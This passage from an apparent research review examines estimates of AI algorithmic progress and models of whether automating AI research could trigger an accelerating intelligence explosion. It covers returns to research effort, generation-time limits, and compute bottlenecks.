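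| Epoch AI, 2026, overall judgement | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Progress has almost certainly been fast, but the estimated ranges for its speed are so wide that choosing a central figure is partly subjective. Epoch AI says its own best guess might change from one day to the next.

The higher figures are also open to doubt. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies that the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 were about a million times as efficient, yet the two models do not look that different in design. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, its original task, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

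Better data probably explains part of the gap. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. But the 3% figure leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so some of the measured gain is an accounting error. Developers also spend billions of dollars on data. If analysts count the benefits of that spending as research output but leave its cost out of research input, research productivity looks higher than it is.

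### Gains that depend on scale

Another difficulty is that an efficiency gain can depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

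Most changes less than doubled efficiency, and some of the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this scale.

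They then repeated the comparison at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. By contrast, the gap between a modern transformer and one with 2017 components stayed roughly the same at every size.

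The other change that helps more at larger scales is a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that developers who followed the earlier rule were using too little text, and that the resulting inefficiency increased with model size.

At 2023 levels of computing, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The move to the transformer contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two changes make up 88% of the total. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study, had estimated that the transformer was worth almost two years of progress and Chinchilla 8 to 16 months, together less than a third of the 11 years.

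This matters for research productivity because such a gain can keep growing after the research ends. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the old one's computation for a small model and a hundredth for a large one. If developers adopt it and move from small models to large ones over the next four years, measured efficiency rises another tenfold without any new ideas. An analyst who divides that rise by the number of researchers credits them with a gain that came from larger training runs.

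The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. As budgets have grown, efficiency has risen steeply relative to an LSTM but much less relative to an early transformer.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had raised a related concern about estimates of r. Each time hardware grew, researchers could look for methods that worked at a scale nobody had tried before, starting with the easy ones. New hardware therefore kept making more easy improvements available. With hardware fixed, the easy improvements would run out and progress would become harder. As evidence, Davidson compares two estimates for image recognition. Efficiency doubles every 16 months in an OpenAI estimate, which tracks a fixed level of performance, and every 9 months in an Epoch estimate.

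The experiments behind the 88% figure are small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating the trend across about five orders of magnitude of computing power, which makes them sensitive to details. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses the first version of the paper, gives the transformer's advantage in 2017 as 91-fold, while the revised version gives 77-fold. The study also leaves out post-training, the later phase when developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning, and it excludes data quality from its totals because the available estimates are so uncertain. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale. Genewein and colleagues, citing other research, still attribute most of the gains to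 many small changes.

Even if the finding is right, it may reflect what researchers were looking for more than what they could have found. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have produced methods for large models because they expected to train large models. If computing budgets had been flat, they would have had good reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, but nobody knows how much they would have found.

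### Values of r for AI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r, the growth of a technology divided by the growth of research effort, for three parts of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. They used a statistical method from Erdil and colleagues' survey that works with an average growth rate, because no reliable year-by-year record of efficiency exists. Chess programs are easier to study because their ratings provide such a record.

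In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest value, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) both include 1, and the wider one runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

Across the three fields, the central estimates average 1.40 for duplication (λ) and 1.01 for depletion (β). A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress 2.6-fold, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They trust the ratio of the two estimates more than either one alone.

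The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort in AI because the main companies publish little of what they do. Counting papers in one area also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers would leave out.

Ho and Whitfill's other approach uses OpenAI's staff and compute directly. Expressed as continuously compounded rates, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (a tripling), staff by 0.85 and spending on compute by 1.3. With staff as the only input,

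r = 1.1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.3

To count compute as well, the two inputs need weights. A company that spends its money well will shift it between researchers and compute until the last dollar adds equally to progress in either use. A 1% increase in an input then raises total research effort by that input's share of spending, expressed as a percentage. Ho and Whitfill put the share of compute at 0.67, the midpoint of their two estimates. Research effort therefore grew by

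0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r falls to 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96. The exact share hardly matters. At 59% r is 0.99, and at 75% it is 0.93, because both inputs were growing so fast.

The price of computing matters more. The 1.3 is the growth rate of spending. If each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, compute grew about 5.5-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, and r drops to about 0.8.

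Cunningham and colleagues reach almost the same result with rounder numbers. They assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, so r is exactly 1. They leave out the computing power that now runs AI assistants, reasoning that its share of spending was probably still small.

The largest uncertainty is in the output. The table keeps OpenAI's inputs fixed and varies only efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 1.5-fold rate for small models and the 2.5-fold rate for frontier models to Gundlach and colleagues. The last column sets λ to 1.

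| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | β, staff and compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 1.08 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.29 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
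| 50-fold | Epoch AI, top of range | 4.60 | 3.40 | 0.3 |

Counting compute lowers r by about a quarter in every row. Using Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency instead of the 2024 estimate doubles r. Most of the efficiency estimates draw largely on models from before the period the OpenAI data covers. If research effort grew more slowly in those earlier years, the values in the table are too low.

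Before he allowed for fixed hardware, Davidson's median was about 3, higher than the central estimates of Ho and Whitfill. These values all describe a period when developers were hiring people and buying chips at the same time, so they don't show what would happen if only the number of researchers grew.

### Why the data do not settle it

OpenAI's research effort rose about 30-fold in three years on the figures above, but it is hard to tell a steady trend from a burst over such a short period. The formula for r assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill call the evidence for this quite weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have sped up progress.

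Staff, experiment compute and the size of training runs also rose together. The computing power behind notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Because all these inputs grew exponentially, almost any of them can be made to explain the rise in efficiency. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to separate the effects of researchers and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models led to opposite conclusions about whether one can replace the other.

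AI companies have much of the missing information. Outsiders have had to guess the training compute of most leading models since 2024, and they know little about how developers divide their budgets between people, experiments and AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could publish these figures without revealing their methods. They also propose a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill go further and propose giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

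The direction of some of these errors is known. Scale-dependent gains make r look too high, because the effect of larger training runs gets attributed to researchers. Counting only the fastest-growing companies makes r look too low, since universities probably added people and chips more slowly. Ho and Whitfill note the counterargument that outside ideas may be less useful to the leading developers because nobody has tested them on large models. Estimates that leave out post-training also understate progress. Nobody has measured these errors well enough to say whether they cancel.

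### Between chips and crops

The central estimates of β for AI fall between those for chips and the American economy. With λ at 1, Ho and Whitfill's values of r imply a β between about 0.5 and 0.8, and the tripling of efficiency at OpenAI implies a β of about 1. Chips have a β of 0.2, the American economy about 3, and most crops between 3 and 7.

For AI to match chips, efficiency would have had to rise about 300-fold a year given OpenAI's inputs, which is well outside Epoch AI's range. To match corn, which has a β of 4.5 on the wider count of research, it would have had to rise only about 1.3-fold a year, just below the lowest estimate in the table. If the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold is right, AI has a β of about 2.8, similar to that of the economy as a whole.

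The comparison depends on the units, as it does for chips. Efficiency measures the computation saved. Ho and Whitfill point out that model intelligence, if it could be measured on a suitable scale, has plausibly grown much more slowly, and that using it as the output would lower r and raise β.

AI stands out more clearly for its speed. With efficiency tripling each year and research effort growing slightly faster, research productivity halves about every seven months, compared with every ten years for chips. The formula for a fixed workforce implies that if OpenAI had frozen both its staff and its research compute, the growth rate of efficiency would have halved within about ten months. The same freeze in chip research would have taken 14 years to halve the growth rate. AI's fast progress so far has therefore depended much more immediately than Moore's law did on research inputs that keep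 multiplying.

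## Models in which better AI means more researchers

In most fields, employers have to recruit extra researchers from outside. Developing a better variety of wheat, for example, doesn't produce more plant breeders. AI that can do research would be an exception. If a developer halves the computing power that each copy of the AI needs, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips and set them all to work on the next improvement.

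Many technologies help a little with their own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It saved some time for researchers, including those designing the next copier, but the effect was tiny and died out almost at once. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips also run the software that engineers use to design chips. They expect AI to have a larger effect because it could take over a growing share of the research, perhaps eventually all of it.

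### How the feedback works

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the effect from Jones's idea production function. For the absolute yearly gain in a technology, the function is

yearly gain in A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and L is research labour, which plays the part of research effort (S). Suppose AI systems do all the research. The labour they supply depends on the computing power available to run them, C, and on how efficiently they use it:

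L = C · A

Putting this into the first equation gives

yearly gain in A = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns the yearly gain into a percentage growth rate:

growth of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With a fixed human workforce, the exponent on A would be −β, so growth would slow whenever depletion (β) was positive. An AI workforce grows with A, which adds λ to the exponent. If computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up when λ is greater than β, continues at the same rate when they are equal, and slows when λ is smaller.

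The threshold is r = 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return to research effort is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, with λ at 0.6. The workforce doubles too, which raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If β is 0.5, the next percentage gain is also 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard. The larger workforce more than makes up for this, and the second doubling takes

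12 × 2^(0.5−0.6) ≈ 11.2 months

If β is 0.9, the next gain is 1.87 times as hard, so the larger workforce can't keep up. The second doubling then takes

12 × 2^(0.9−0.6) ≈ 14.8 months

The differences build up over successive doublings:

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
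| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 30 years |

In the first column, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 years in total. Mathematicians use the term "singularity" for a date at which a quantity becomes infinite. According to Ord, probably nobody in the field expects a literal singularity. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before that date, but it could still describe AI progress well over a large range.

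When r is below 1, the feedback still raises growth if the supply of chips is growing, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. If C grows at a steady rate c, growth in A settles at λc/(β−λ), compared with λc/β for a human workforce that grows at the same rate. In the last column of the table, computing power growing 30% a year would eventually sustain 60% growth in efficiency, three times the 20% that a human workforce growing 30% a year would sustain.

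The derivation ignores human researchers and the computing power that experiments need. It considers only research that makes AI systems cheaper to run, although research could also make them more intelligent. Ord therefore describes the result as a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound.

### The initial jump

Progress could also jump when AI research is automated, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading developers currently employ thousands.

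Such a workforce would speed up research by much less than its size suggests. Using a λ of 0.75, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that 100 times the research effort in one year is equivalent to speeding up research about 30-fold for that year.

If the workforce then stays the same size, the speed-up fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put technology growth across the whole economy at 1.25% a year and β at 2.4. With these values, 100 times the research effort would raise that growth to almost 40% a year, but depletion would halve the rate within about 13 months.

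The same paper calculates that for technology to advance ten times as fast as usual for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, reaching more than 600 times its original size. An AI workforce that expands as AI improves could supply some of this growth, so r matters even after a very large initial jump.

The value of λ may fall as the workforce grows. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's logarithmic version of the model, λ starts at 0.75 and drops below 0.5 once research effort has doubled. If β were 0.5, the feedback would stop accelerating progress almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also raises limits on parallel work as a possible cause of delay.

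### Forecasts for software alone

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI fully automates AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who draw on related work by Davidson, put the chance at roughly even.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate how far the acceleration would go. They imagine an AI developer replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. The developer's computing power then stays fixed.

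Their model includes experiment compute, which Ord's derivation does not. A parameter α gives the weight of research labour relative to experiments, and r becomes αλ/β. With their median values of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, r is 1.2. The two worked cases above leave out experiments, which is equivalent to setting α to 1.

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with values drawn from a range for each main input:

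| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Return to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Combined weight of extra labour, αλ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each year in the third row is a year of overall AI progress at recent rates, or about a tenfold gain in efficiency. In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

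On these assumptions, software progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump. There is also about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing computing power, three years of overall progress without any new chips requires six years' worth of software progress.

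The initial jump accounts for most of the median result. In a run of the published equations with the median values, software at first doubles about every 11 days instead of every three months. The pace then rises by only about a sixth before r falls to 1, which happens within three months. After about five months, progress is slower than it was at the start. Three years of overall progress still fit into about ten months, mainly because the pace jumps eightfold on the first day.

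Making ten years of progress in one year would usually take a real acceleration. Davidson and Houlden say this requires both that software can improve more than ten-billion-fold before reaching its limits and that r stays high until software nears them. They expect that making 30 years of progress in one year would take a major change in how AI works or enormous room for improvement.

### Where the inputs come from

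Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on interviews with five AI researchers. When asked directly how much overall AI progress would speed up, the researchers gave estimates from 2-fold to 20-fold, averaging 5-fold. Their estimates for the separate sources of the speed-up came to an average of 14-fold. Doubling these averages to convert them to software progress gives 10-fold and 28-fold.

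The model itself gives a speedup of about 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed supply of experiment compute. Making each one think 30 times as fast speeds up progress a further 5.5-fold, because faster thinking causes no extra duplication. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

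The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and goes through five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---:|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main phase of training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
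| Software has less room to improve by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are larger than the distance between the final figure and the threshold. Without the allowance for more capable models, r would be about 0.6. With that allowance but without improvements made after the main phase of training, it would be about 0.8. Omitting any of the three reductions would put r at 1.6 or higher. The median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

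Davidson and Houlden also estimate r by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI, ignoring better capabilities, and get about 1 to 2. This method avoids the most speculative adjustment but still depends on a rough allowance for later improvements.

The limits of software are even more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI system able to take over the research uses about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does over 30 years of learning. They then add up the gains from ways AI could learn more efficiently than people, such as studying only relevant material. The total is 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond human learning, but they lower the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

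A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that much of the forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* rests on guesses by five employees of AI companies, and that the paper gives no justification for its allowance for parallel work. The commenter worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they know of no good evidence for λ, and describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

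Two other versions of the model test some of its simplifications:

| Version | At least 3 years of progress in one year | At least 10 years of progress in one year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main version | 57% | 18% |
| Training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up | 57% | 19% |
| AI takes over research gradually | 59% | 32% |

The gradual version gives a higher chance of extreme acceleration, presumably because it starts earlier, when r is higher and software is further from its limits. The agreement between the versions lends only limited support to the forecast, because they share most of their guesses.

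Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, by contrast, r falls below 1 within months. The assumption about how r changes is thus as important as its starting value.

Other researchers expect much less acceleration. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that it would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

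### Adding chips and the wider economy

AI could also help design chips, and the income it generates could pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two kinds of feedback: advances in one area of research help another, and higher economic output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

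This could push progress past the threshold even when software alone falls short. In the earlier case, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, if each doubling of efficiency also leads to 41% more chips, AI labour rises 2.8-fold instead of twofold. That is just enough to offset depletion, so progress continues at a constant rate. With more chips than that, it accelerates.

According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

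In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

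The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast from today. Genewein and colleagues also caution that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. In finite systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

### Acceleration without a singularity

Ord argues that these models make a singularity look easier to reach than it is. One reason is that they make the yearly gain in A proportional to a fixed power of A, so any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Other equations allow such growth to continue forever without A ever becoming infinite.

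Suppose the yearly gain is proportional to A × log(A). This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they shared ideas. The percentage growth rate would then rise by the same amount with each doubling of A, so the time per doubling would shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. If each doubling instead took half as long as the last, the total time would be finite.

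The table compares illustrative patterns that might follow automation:

| Pattern | Months for each successive doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that fades | 1.5, 1.8, 2.3, 2.8, … | Growth keeps slowing |
| Lasting speed-up | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, … | Faster exponential growth |
| Acceleration without a singularity | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4, … | Faster than any exponential, but always finite |
| Acceleration to a singularity | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, … | Infinite after 24 months |

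The last two patterns look the same for the first two doublings, so it is hard to tell from an early acceleration whether a singularity will follow. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but never reach a singularity.

On its own, this objection is modest. Ord accepts that only a narrow range of equations produces the third pattern when improvement is continuous, and that depletion or duplication could easily move growth out of that range.

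### Generation time

Ord's other objection, which has wider consequences, is that AI systems don't improve continuously. A developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements become.

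Suppose A starts at 1 and its yearly gain equals A². In the continuous model, A becomes infinite after one year. If each improvement takes a year to have any effect, A is 2 after the first year and reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next four years. That growth is very fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of steps can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

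A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The total improvement must also have no upper limit, but each round can add the same amount to A. Ord concludes that shorter rounds matter more for a singularity than larger improvements.

In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), AI researchers run on chips whose speed doubles after two years of research. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. After four years, speed would be infinite. Ord points out that making faster chips also takes ever more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly a factory can produce a new generation.

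Generation times vary widely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while a better method for the main phase of training might take months. An AI system could improve the software that organises its own work within seconds, but Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

This argument weakens forecasts of a literal singularity the most, such as the six-year result of Davidson and colleagues. It weakens Davidson and Houlden's forecast much less, because their model already includes a limit on software and they forecast three years of progress in one year, which doesn't require a singularity.

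The closest thing to a reply to Ord's paper is a version of Davidson and Houlden's model that predates it. In this version, the length of a training run must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, so developers use some efficiency gains to train faster instead of building better models. In a typical accelerating case, software has to double six times instead of five before the pace doubles. The forecast barely changes, partly because the same rule makes later slowdowns more gradual.

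But this version sets no minimum length for a training run, which is the assumption Ord disputes. It also applies the rule only after the initial jump. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more. To shorten in proportion to an eightfold speed-up, a three-month run would have to finish in about 11 days. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the jump already allows for training time, but they don't model it separately.

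Developers might get around long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model, or by finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but say it is unclear how far either could go. Ord suggests governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

If generation time has a minimum, Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. Progress would start at the steady rate set by human researchers and accelerate as AI took over and shortened each round. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster steady rate, provided that each round still improved AI by the same percentage. Eventually it would slow as AI approached its limits.

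Ord thinks even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

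## Experiments and computing power as limits on automated research

Models that treat better AI as an increase in the number of researchers don't specify what laboratories and chips those researchers would have. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI researcher has to train models to find out whether a new method works. If AI adds a million researchers but the number of laboratories and chips stays the same, most of the added researchers may be waiting for results.

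### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, and "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between tasks so as to make the fastest progress. The effect of AI then depends on three quantities:

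- the share of tasks that AI performs
- its productivity at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how far slow work on one task holds back the whole project

The model represents bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which sets how the outputs of separate tasks combine. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI then raises one output without limit. If θ is 1, the combined output is an ordinary average and also rises without limit. If θ is −1, the combined output is a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest values, and it cannot exceed 2.

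### When AI does 80% of the work

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on reading, coding and analysis and 20 on experiments. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a 3.6-fold speed-up. If AI does that part 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Even if AI does it instantly, the 20 days of experiments remain, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

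Jones's model allows a larger speedup than this, because a laboratory that no longer pays for 80% of the work can spend that money on the other 20%. Suppose people did all the work at first and θ is −1. As before, AI that does its 80% instantly makes progress five times as fast. The laboratory then has five times as much money for experiments, and if that buys five times as many experiments, progress becomes five times faster again, reaching 25 times the original pace.

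The fivefold cap therefore applies to work that money can't speed up, such as following patients for five years after a treatment. If the remaining work is pipetting, the laboratory can speed it up by hiring more technicians.

In his main examples, Jones assumes that machines already account for a third of research spending. The table uses his formula with θ = −1 and infinite productivity for all machines, including those laboratories already use.

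| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 80% | 56-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

Even the first row is optimistic, since AI can't make a particle accelerator infinitely productive. If AI perfects only half of the machine tasks and takes over none of the tasks people do, the speed-up is 1.44-fold.

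Jones defines AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did for economic growth. With θ at −1, AI must take over about half of today's human tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible. If it takes over 60% of tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive, and at 80%, about ten times. Beyond the halfway point, automating more tasks is therefore a good substitute for raising machines' productivity at each task.

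These figures describe only the initial jump, before depletion erodes it.

### How strong bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on θ. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they measured how the contributions of different people combine, and the contributions of people and machines may combine differently.

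Jones also gives historical examples. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a regression, a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight just as dramatically. These examples are suggestive, but depletion could explain part of the pattern. If the remaining questions were getting harder over the same decades, computers may have helped a great deal while only keeping progress from slowing.

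The limits on automated research should differ between fields. Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, and much less in drug development. Research on AI itself falls between the two because it needs no laboratory work, but its experiments use large amounts of computing power.

### Replacing computing power with researchers

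In AI research, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, which means each is of limited use without the other. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

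The table shows how much total research effort rises when research labour grows and compute stays fixed. It weights labour and compute equally and leaves out duplication.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 7.5-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 17-fold | 32-fold | 270-fold |
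| Unlimited | 2-fold | 512-fold | unlimited | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, the supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Near that ceiling, extra copies of an AI researcher add almost no effort to offset depletion (β), so growth slows however many copies there are. But if σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling can be so high that progress speeds up a great deal before it slows.

Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would keep accelerating with both chips and human staff fixed:

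- If σ is above 1, duplication (λ) must exceed β, the same condition as in models without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

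The middle case is a common assumption. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier growth model, used it for compute and scientists, and so do Davidson and Houlden. It still sets a high threshold. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply a weight of about two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour, so the return to research effort (r) would have to exceed 3. Of the estimates of r for OpenAI that count both staff and compute, only the one based on the very top of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic efficiency is that high. Davidson and Houlden reach the threshold more easily because they give labour half the weight and also count gains in what AI can do.

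### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending choices of four leading AI companies, assuming that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. Under this assumption, they can infer σ from how much compute per employee changes when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

Computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs. This happens when two inputs are substitutes, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58.

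The second version of the model counts experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as expected if researchers and experiments are complements. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

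The same records thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of large experiments. The table gives both estimates for each of the paper's checks.

| Data or method | σ, computing power | σ, large experiments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
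| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay used to isolate the effect of wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

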